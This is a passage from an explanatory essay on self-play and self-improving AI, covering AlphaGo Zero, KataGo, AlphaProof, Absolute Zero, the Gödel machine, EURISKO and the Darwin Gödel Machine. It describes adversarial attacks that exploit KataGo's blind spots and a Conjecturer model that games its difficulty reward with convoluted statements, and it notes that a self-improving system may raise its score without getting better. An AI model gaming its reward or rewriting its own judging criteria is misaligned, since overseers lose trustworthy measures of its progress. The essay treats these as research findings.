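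Self-play was only part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. In a separate comparison, switching to a newer type of network from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore came from tools that people had developed for other purposes.

### What the researchers had to supply

AlphaGo Zero started without any Go strategy, but it had several advantages that many problems don't offer. Two later DeepMind programs, AlphaZero and MuZero, managed without some of them:

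| Advantage | What it does in AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Let the search work out the position after each move | Still necessary | Learns its own substitute for planning |
| Cheap simulation | Provides millions of practice games | Still necessary | Still necessary for practice |
| A clear winner | Supplies z | Also handles draws | Also handles points scored during play |
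| Discrete moves | Give the network a fixed list to rate | Still necessary | Still necessary |
| Full information | Lets the search foresee every possible reply | Still necessary | Still necessary for games between players |
| An equal opponent | Keeps the results informative | Still necessary | Unnecessary in single-player games |

A program that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent, an advantage that is easy to overlook. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results give almost no information about which of the beginner's moves were good. Two equal players each win about half the time, however weak they are, so their results are more informative.

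People usually stop a game of Go when they agree who owns which area, but a program that starts with random moves can't rely on such an agreement. To get a clear winner, the researchers used a formal scoring rule that works for any final position.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, their program, AlphaZero, did not treat rotated or reflected positions as equivalent, because that works in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise.

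AlphaZero won 100-game matches against the chess program Stockfish (28 wins, 72 draws, no losses), the shogi program Elmo (90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses) and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days (60 wins, 40 losses). It trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 on shogi and 34 on Go, using 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the games. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have selected positions far more narrowly.

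The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. Its method was general, but each trained network played only one game. People also had to design how to present each game to the network, using 17 grids of numbers for a Go position, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. This is the same kind of work as writing a task environment for the General Problem Solver, though much less of it.

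MuZero learned to plan without knowing the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to turn a position into a set of internal numbers and to update them for each move it considered. The numbers only have to be useful for predicting rewards, values and the search's preferred moves, so they don't have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, most of which have no opponent.

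Search helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go, and using more than about 100 simulations per move barely improved its scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may be the reason. MuZero also needed a lot of practice in the real games. Its main version used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. A version that learned from less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was about 7 times the human level, compared with about 20 times for the main version.

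### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close a real program comes to this. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's. They trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

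The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the formal rules still gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after only 0.13% as much training as KataGo had received. Because these wins could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers blocked the trick and trained another adversary.

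The new adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, apparently before KataGo detects any danger. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Yet amateurs can easily beat the adversary. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

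The cause is probably a gap in KataGo's training data. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo trains on the tiny fraction that its own style of play produces. If two copies of KataGo rarely build such rings, the network has few examples from which to learn how to judge them. The verifier scored every game correctly, so it didn't cause the problem.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated adversary still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After more of this training, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo running 65,536 simulations per move. The extra training seems to have made attacks harder without removing KataGo's weakness in positions that people handle easily.

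KataGo's victories over ordinary opponents still count, but these losses limit what one can infer from them. A person who understands how capture works can apply the idea to a ring of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something closer to a collection of special cases, like those researchers found when they studied how language models do arithmetic. A meta-solver that tests its solvers only on problems it invents could miss similar gaps.

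### AlphaGo Zero as evidence in the debate

Yudkowsky was impressed by the speed of the progress and the simplicity of the program. In two years, computers went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign its own learning method, but Yudkowsky argued that if ordinary improvements to a program's design could produce such a rapid gain, something that looks like foom might not even require self-improvement.

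The two years came at the end of about 30 years of work, traced in Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who reproduced AlphaGo Zero. GnuGo, a program made of hand-written rules, was better than about a quarter of casual players. Tree search, introduced in 2006, raised this to about 90%. The first AlphaGo was, in effect, the result of one round of improving the network and the search by hand, and AlphaGo Master was the result of several more. AlphaGo Zero automated this cycle after people had made it work by hand.

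Hanson counted the program as one more tool and defended this with an analogy to terrorism. A large attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every quiet day is weak evidence that they are not, so the whole record may show no change. Similarly, he argued, we should expect an impressive general tool now and then, even if such tools will never be enough for AGI.

AlphaGo Zero's training procedure builds most of the solver itself, whereas a sorting method is a part that programmers use when they build one. Treating AlphaGo Zero as just one more tool is a sensible warning against reacting to headlines, but it misses this difference. Several readers objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complex combination of tools. GnuGo had separate modules for invasions, openings, endgames and races to capture, full of numbers its programmers had tuned by hand. AlphaGo Zero has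 none of these and plays far better.

The smaller AlphaGo Zero network still contains a lot of detail, about 23 million learned numbers according to its published design. Training set those numbers, so no programmer had to write or manage them.

Some human knowledge of Go is still useful. KataGo uses a few hand-made inputs, including one marking stones that can be captured in a "ladder", a simple sequence that beginners learn early but AlphaGo Zero took a long time to discover. Together with other changes to the network and the training, these inputs made KataGo learn several orders of magnitude more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program. The finished method is short, but making it run took a lot of work. Modern Descartes describes "countless bugs" in scoring, search and the shuffling of data, and the surprising amount of effort that went into tools for finding them.

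One reader who leaned towards Hanson's view thought a single program was weak evidence, but said he would change his mind if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex. AlphaZero appeared that December and did more with fewer special features, and MuZero later learned without being given the rules. The trend he had asked for continued within games, which is evidence against Hanson's view. It is weaker evidence about the wider economy, where few jobs offer perfect scoring and unlimited practice.

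Later events fit Hanson's view better on whether one team could keep a decisive lead. Yudkowsky had said that if nobody else could build an AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Other groups soon built their own versions. By 2019, KataGo could beat ELF OpenGo after training that would take one graphics processor 513 days, or several dozen processors a couple of weeks. But DeepMind had published its method, and a laboratory that kept such a method secret might have stayed ahead for longer.

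The most useful comment on Clemmensen's proposal came from a reader who distinguished the trained network, which plays one game, from the whole system, which can learn to play many. The system is a working meta-solver for a narrow class of problems, because it takes the rules of a board game and produces a strong player. The reader then asked whether another AI could do the tinkering that people had done to build the system. AlphaGo Zero provides little evidence on that, since its researchers chose the network, search algorithm and loss function themselves.

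## Can the same method train a program that builds solvers?

Clemmensen's proposal can be treated as a single-player game in which the player builds a solver. The position is a partly built solver, a move adds one tool, and the game ends when the player declares the solver finished. A verifier then runs the solver on test cases and scores it. AlphaGo Zero's search and training could stay much the same, with a network that suggests the next tool and estimates the chance of success.

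For the school timetable, the opening position is an empty program. One move might add a sort that puts the chemistry lessons first, and the next a tree search that places them. The score could be the number of lessons that the finished program places without a clash. The conditions that made Go easy to learn hold here only in part:

| Condition in Go | When building a solver |
|---|---|
| Exact rules | Hold if every tool is software, because a computer can work out what a partial program does |
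| Cheap simulation | Holds if test runs are short and need nothing outside the computer |
| A clear winner | Holds only if somebody can write a verifier |
| Discrete moves | Mostly hold, though some tools have settings with endless possible values |
| Full information | Holds for the program itself, but the tests may leave out cases that matter |
| An equal opponent | Missing, so something else has to keep the difficulty right |

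A solver-builder also needs a supply of problems, which wasn't necessary for Go because every game starts from the same empty board and the two players create all the positions they learn from. M needs many different problems, because if it practises only on timetabling, it will probably learn to build only timetabling solvers. The problems must also be at a suitable level of difficulty, and each needs its own verifier.

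### Learning to sort from smaller programs

*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) introduces AlphaNPI, a system that plays a small version of this game. AlphaNPI works on a list of numbers with two pointers, and its basic moves shift a pointer or swap two numbers. The user supplies a library of programs to learn, a test for whether each one has worked, and a hierarchy that limits which programs can call which. AlphaNPI gets a reward of 1 if a program passes its test and 0 if it fails.

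It learns the simplest programs first, such as one that moves both pointers back to the start of the list. Each learned program becomes a single move, like a swap. When the tree search chooses such a move, a smaller search runs inside the main one to carry it out.

The final task was bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. According to InstaDeep, the company where most of the researchers worked, sorting n numbers with basic moves alone can take up to 5n² of them. That is 245 moves for seven numbers and 18,000 for sixty. AlphaNPI trained on lists of two to seven numbers, and the researchers then tested it on 40 random lists of each longer length:

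| Numbers in the list | Sorted with search | Sorted by the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 85% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% |
| 100 | 40% | 10% |

In a second version, a program could call itself to handle a shorter list. After training on lists of two to four numbers, this version sorted every test list of 100 numbers when it used search. The same approach worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. After training with only two disks, it solved the puzzle with 12, which takes at least 4,095 moves.

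AlphaNPI did badly without the library of smaller programs. After practising on lists of up to four numbers with only the basic moves, it sorted 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six. People had therefore done an important part of M's job by choosing the intermediate programs. DreamCoder, by contrast, found its own intermediate functions for sorting.

Earlier networks of this type had to be trained on every step of many correct runs. With AlphaNPI, Pierrot and colleagues showed that a pass-or-fail test could replace those demonstrations. Nobody needs AlphaNPI to sort lists, since an ordinary bubble sort takes a few lines of code and never fails.

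### Finding new algorithms

DeepMind applied the AlphaZero method to problems where people didn't know the best answer. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes AlphaTensor, which searches for algorithms that multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Each such algorithm corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. Each move in AlphaTensor's game subtracts one piece from the array, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

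The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Using his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 49. AlphaTensor found a way that takes 47, though it only works in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If checking a method produces an array of zeros, the method works for all matrices, so the verifier needs little computation and makes no mistakes. Finding methods is still hard, and nobody knows the fewest multiplications needed even for 3 × 3 matrices.

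AlphaDev is closer to Clemmensen's idea because it writes programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it built short sorting routines from processor instructions. Each move adds one instruction, and one wrong instruction can break the whole program. The position includes the program so far and the contents of the computer's memory after the program runs on test inputs, and the score depends on correctness and speed.

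AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its routine for four numbers has 28, the same as the human version, and its routine for five has 42, compared with 46. One saving came from simplifying a step that calculated the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already made sure that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough.

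AlphaDev's gains in speed were smaller than some of its reductions in length. It shortened a routine that sorts any list of up to five numbers from 115 instructions to 63. When Mankowitz and colleagues trained it for speed instead, its version took about 6% less time than the human-written one. AlphaDev's routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers are now part of a standard C++ library with several million users.

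This is a working meta-solver for a narrow class of problems, since it takes a specification and produces a reusable program. But the programs have only tens of instructions, and short sorts are unusually easy to check. Five different numbers can be arranged in only 120 orders, so a computer can test a sorting program on all of them, whereas nobody could test a timetabler on every possible school. DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to revise much longer programs.

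### Training a prover for one theorem

AlphaProof, one of the two systems that DeepMind entered in the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, extends the method to a much wider range of problems. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues treat the position as a list of what the program still has to prove, and a move as a "tactic", a small program that advances the proof by a step. Lean checks each step. Because tactics are text, there is no fixed list of moves to rate, so the network generates promising ones for the search to try. The program loses a point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

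Hubert and colleagues point out that theorem proving, unlike Go, has no single starting position that leads to all the others. People had written far too few problems in Lean to train on, so the researchers trained a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal ones. Even mistranslated problems were useful for training, because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement and Lean can check either kind of proof.

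The network first learned from about 300 billion word fragments of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written. The main stage of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 chip-days, the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

If a long search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can generate many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on them. This is among the closest things yet to Clemmensen's M, because the system trains a special solver for a hard problem. On past Olympiad problems and a set of university competition problems, this extra training raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a search that used 12 chip-hours per problem.

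The amount of computing required is a serious drawback. Many of the gains came within the first 50 chip-days per problem, but that is a hundred times as much computing as the 12-hour search. Some runs continued for hundreds of chip-days. A special prover also has little use once it has found the proof, whereas a school can run its timetabler every year.

### Models that set their own problems

People wrote AlphaProof's problems, though a machine translated them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to set its own problems. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer runs the program to get the right answer, so the model doesn't need to know it when setting the problem.

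The same model plays both roles. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, r is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If it succeeds in seven, the proposer earns 0.125, and if it succeeds in all eight or none, the proposer earns nothing. This reward favours problems near the limit of the solver's ability, so it serves much the same purpose as an equal opponent in Go. But the proposer earns the most for problems that the solver gets right only once, perhaps by luck.

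The researchers tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already specialised in code, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though this training used only code. The model also scored 1.8 points higher than the best of several similar models trained on thousands of problems that people had selected. This suggests that training in a field where answers are easy to check can improve a model's performance in another field, at least when the two are as closely related as programming and mathematics.

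The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. Qwen had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the gains depended on what the model could do beforehand. The Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because even a random game of Go has a winner, but an untrained network would almost never write a working program.

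Learning to set better problems also contributed only a small part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues started with a general Qwen model that scored 39.8. Its score rose to 46.8 when they trained it both to set problems and to solve them, and to 45.4 when they trained it only to solve them.

R-Zero, also from 2025, doesn't use the Python check. It starts with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that sets reasoning problems and a Solver that answers them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains that R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the Challenger for problems near the limit of the Solver's ability. R-Zero can therefore train on questions that no program can check, but the only evidence for an answer is that the Solver gives it most often.

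### Why the training stalls

AlphaGo Zero's longer run lasted 40 days, but language models that set their own problems tend to improve quickly and then stall or get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* attributes this to the models drifting towards setting problems that are trivial or impossible. All of the solver's attempts at such a problem get the same score, so training can't favour one attempt over another.

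#### Problems that earn rewards but teach nothing

A problem can also be of the right difficulty and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 Lean theorems for much longer than earlier experiments. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a "Conjecturer" posed a related but simpler problem.

When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty, it eventually wrote long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. These statements raised the Conjecturer's score, and the solver could prove many of them, but they didn't help the solver with the theorems that the researchers cared about. In another version, the researchers didn't give the Conjecturer the unsolved theorems,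 and the training worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set.

Bailey and colleagues added a "Guide", a copy of the original model that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty, so the Conjecturer had to do well on both to earn a high reward. With the Guide, the Conjecturer's problems stayed about as long as the original theorems. The small model eventually proved more of the 3,323 theorems than a related model almost a hundred times its size proved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on these same theorems and made 6.3 million attempts in all.

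A better sign is that it made steady progress on the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, and proved almost 10% of them. But the fitted curve still levels off at 67.1% of the full set, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. The researchers also wrote the Guide's instructions by looking for flaws in the problems generated over a long trial run, so people still did some of the tinkering that M is supposed to automate.

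#### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can make a solver give nearly the same answer each time it tries a problem. The solver then tends to get each problem either always right or always wrong, which leaves the proposer with no reward to learn from. Bailey and colleagues saw this happen with one widely used training method. They avoided it by using a different method that trains only on correct answers to problems the solver gets right at most half the time.

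The damage may not show in a model's main score. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) discusses earlier findings that repeated training can make a model's first answer correct more often but also make its answers less varied and the model worse at unfamiliar problems. The apparent improvement came partly from a bias towards easier problems.

#### Wrong answers that reinforce themselves

Training on majority votes can make a model more confident in its mistakes. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. With enough attempts, the mistake will nearly always win the vote. Training then makes the mistake more common, and the next vote is even more one-sided. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* describes models that ended up giving the same answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

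*Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven combinations of rewards and filters on two tasks, predicting what Python programs print and calculating results in a tiny invented language. When the solver's reward came only from its own answers, giving the proposer the correct answers surprisingly made the collapse faster. One possible explanation is that the proposer gets better at finding questions the solver consistently gets wrong, and the solver then trains on those mistakes.

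*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, cites the same study as evidence that self-play needs both a filter that keeps out bad problems and a reward tied to something outside the model. If either is missing, training normally collapses. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports evidence that the filter matters more for stability than the exact design of the reward. It also describes how, once a model has learned all it can from its own problems, further training mostly teaches it to repeat what it already does.

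Most of these experiments used small models, and larger ones may generate better problems and improve for longer before they stall. But size alone wouldn't correct a wrong majority vote.

### Could it derive chemistry from physics?

Clemmensen's example was to work upward from quantum electrodynamics to nuclear physics and then chemistry. If this were a game, each position would be a partial theory, and each move would add a mathematical step or an approximation. The verifier would compare the theory's predictions with calculations from the deeper law or with experimental results.

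The reader who objected that matter is hard to simulate, unlike Go, was right about exact simulation. In quantum mechanics, describing n particles that can each be in one of two states generally takes 2^n numbers. For 50 particles, that is about 10^15 numbers, which would fill around 18,000 one-terabyte disks. Each additional particle doubles that. A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, and each has far more than two possible states.

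Chemists get around this with approximations. Doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take roughly 8 times as long in one common method and 128 times as long in a more accurate one. In 2008 physicists used supercomputers and the theory of quarks to calculate the proton's mass to within a few per cent. Calculations like these could be used to verify simpler rules.

Whether that would be practical depends on how long each test takes. One of AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 80 seconds on one machine. If a chemistry test took an hour, 4.9 million tests would need about 45 times as much machine time as AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, and a large company could pay for that. If each test took a week of laboratory work, one laboratory would need about 94,000 years. The method might therefore work for small molecules long before it worked for most of biochemistry.

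When the verifier is approximate, a search for high scores may find theories that match the approximation's errors. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that a rule is missing, such as the strong force, or only that the search was too short or the approximation too crude.

The derivation would probably need people to choose intermediate goals long before it reached biochemistry, since AlphaNPI needed human-chosen goals just to sort six numbers. A modern language model could suggest goals for each stage, but it was trained on chemistry textbooks, so deriving known chemistry would show little about whether it could discover something new.

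### Which problems have cheap verifiers?

The method works best where a computer can check answers quickly and there is little that the check could miss:

| Kind of problem | Usual verifier | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Lean | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Very short algorithms | Algebra or a test of every case | Very little |
| Ordinary software | Automated tests | Cases that nobody thought to test |
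| Timetables and delivery routes | A program that counts broken rules | Wishes that nobody wrote down |
| Engineering designs | A simulator | Differences between the simulator and reality |
| Drugs and materials | Experiments, often slow and expensive | Rare or long-term effects |
| Teaching, management and essays | A person's or a model's judgement | Whatever the judge gets wrong |

Much of the work in Hanson's broad economy belongs near the bottom of the table. Even software projects require decisions about what customers want, which no automated test can settle.

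Some researchers are extending self-set problems to new kinds of material. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a role for writing code that draws pictures, so a model can practise visual reasoning without a collection of images. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to long documents and mentions similar work on games and on agents, which are models that act to carry out tasks. SPICE, a 2025 system, bases its problems on existing documents, which gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. The document can support the answer, but the system depends on people having written reliably about the subject.

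Open-ended tasks are harder because there may be no answer to look up. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* warns that a reward from a judge can only be as good as the judge. It describes efforts to train models to evaluate other evaluations and to have groups of models check one another's work.

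Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly, so self-play may not need a perfect verifier either. But the less often the solver succeeds, the more reliable the verifier has to be. Suppose a verifier accepts every good answer but also 1% of bad ones. If half of the solver's answers are good, about 99% of those that pass will be good. If only one answer in a thousand is good, about ten bad answers will pass for each good one, and training will mostly reward mistakes. An imperfect verifier can therefore help a model improve at what it already does fairly well, but on problems the model almost never solves, the verifier would have to be nearly as reliable as Lean.

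## What happens when a meta-solver is set to improve itself?

A meta-solver that rewrites itself needs a way to check whether the new version is better, which is harder than checking a proof or a timetable. A meta-solver is good if it builds good solvers, but a self-improving one also has to lead to good later versions of itself, and nobody can test those until they exist.

Such a system might change four different things:

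| What changes | What this could mean for the school timetable |
|---|---|
| The solution, S_P | The timetabler places more lessons without a clash |
| The stock of tools, T | M saves the timetabler's clash-finder and uses it again for delivery routes |
| The way of building solvers, M | M starts trying half-finished drafts on last year's data |
| The way of judging changes, J | M starts counting teachers' complaints as well as clashes |

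AlphaGo Zero changed only its solution. DreamCoder also changed its tools and retrained the guide that chose among them, but it did not change the procedures its designers had written for doing both. Recursive self-improvement requires changes to M that make M better at changing itself. A system that works towards a score may find ways to raise it without getting better, so most designers prevent the system from changing J.

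### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The design builds on Hutter's and Levin's search algorithms.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, any known facts about its environment, and its utility, which is usually its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. While the problem-solver works, the searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace the problem-solver, the proof searcher or both, so the machine can in principle change T, M and J as well as its solutions.

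Schmidhuber argues that each switch is optimal because a rewrite must be better than leaving the code alone, and the value of leaving it alone includes everything the present searcher might find later. Suppose the machine expects 50 points if it never changes its software, and one rewrite would raise this to 60 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher has a 70% chance of soon finding a different rewrite worth 100, leaving the code alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. The 60-point rewrite therefore fails the test, even though it would be an immediate improvement.

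The Gödel machine also addresses the main weakness of Levin's and Hutter's methods, the enormous constant factors that come from their fixed search procedures. It could reduce the constant by replacing its own searcher with a faster one, if it could prove that the replacement was worthwhile.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber adds that a machine with limited time and memory can't use improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

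In practice, the bigger problem is that most useful changes don't have proofs of this kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a program built around a language model. The tool may help one model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained. A proof would need axioms that predict what the model will write and what its users will ask for. The machine could more easily prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, but gains like that don't help it write better timetablers.

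### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat had already tried self-modification without proofs in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before he started Cyc. His earlier program AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the counting numbers, multiplication and primes. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalls that AM made superintelligent machines seem close, but that no line of automated mathematicians followed. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) reports that AM apparently stalled because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

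The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as it would any other subject. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that did this. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic could modify another heuristic, or even itself. The program could therefore change M as well as its tools and solutions.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, and another won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The program ran simulated battles overnight, for about 1,300 hours of computing in all. Lenat went through the results in the mornings, removing bad ideas and encouraging good ones, so he was acting as part of J throughout. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said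 neither could have won alone.

Lenat and Brown traced AM's early success to the programming language Lisp. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short program often produces another meaningful concept. For example, removing one step from a test of whether two lists are identical can produce a test of whether they have the same length, which leads to the idea of number. But heuristics could take pages of Lisp, and changing them at random usually produced nonsense.

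In EURISKO, Lenat broke each heuristic into many small labelled parts so that small changes would be meaningful again. This worked for a while, but he had designed the labels himself, and new kinds of ideas needed new labels. He later decided that the program's deepest limitation was its lack of general knowledge about the world, which led him to Cyc. Most of this evidence comes from Lenat's own accounts, but he identified a real problem, which is that a system can improve itself by trial and error only if a reasonable share of the changes it tries are meaningful.

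### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models can propose sensible changes to long programs, which random editing rarely does. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used this ability in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, an early attempt at self-improvement with language models.

The experiment began with a short "improver" program that takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver was then given its own code to improve. Each candidate improver's score was based on how good its solutions were on a set of ordinary programming problems. The highest-scoring candidate became the next improver, and the process repeated. The improver was a small M that edited itself, while J and the model's weights (its learned numbers) stayed fixed. Each improver could call the model only a limited number of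 times.

With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average over a few rounds. The changes it generated used known search methods, such as keeping several candidates at once or combining parts of good ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse, so M became better at improving other programs only when the model was already capable enough. An improver evolved on one problem also did better than the original on five new ones. On a satisfiability task, the original improver raised the score from 0 to 21%, and the evolved one raised it to 75%. The experiments covered only a few rounds on small problems, so they are weak evidence about whether such gains could continue.

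### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run software. Since the agent is software too, it can edit its own code. They started with a simple agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each of 80 rounds had four steps:

1. The system picks an earlier agent from an archive.
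2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that this agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries a set of coding tasks, and the system adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The system favours agents with high scores and few working descendants. For the choice of parent, an agent that solves a share α of the tasks and has n working children gets the weight

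1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent with a score of 50% and four children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps the search from relying on a single line of descent. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

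The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions. One always used the original agent to edit the others, so better agents never took over the editing. Another had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. The third always edited the top scorer. All used the same 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real Python projects, and on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages:

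| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered more than self-modification. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. It made almost no progress without the archive, but it still gained 19 points when the original agent did all the editing. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents also make better editors. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent was the only editor.

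The runs being compared didn't cost the same, however. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the first two reduced versions cost around $10,000 each. Some of the 11 points may come from the extra spending, though the fixed editor's gains had tapered off early. SWE-bench results from one run could also be partly due to luck. On Polyglot, three full runs averaged 40.7% and varied little.

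The changes were practical ones that a human programmer might make. The best agent could view selected lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one. These are changes to T and, because the agent does its own editing, also to M. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the agents' code and the archive as changeable, and the model and the test feedback as outside resources. The rule for choosing parents and the instructions for proposing improvements also stayed fixed.

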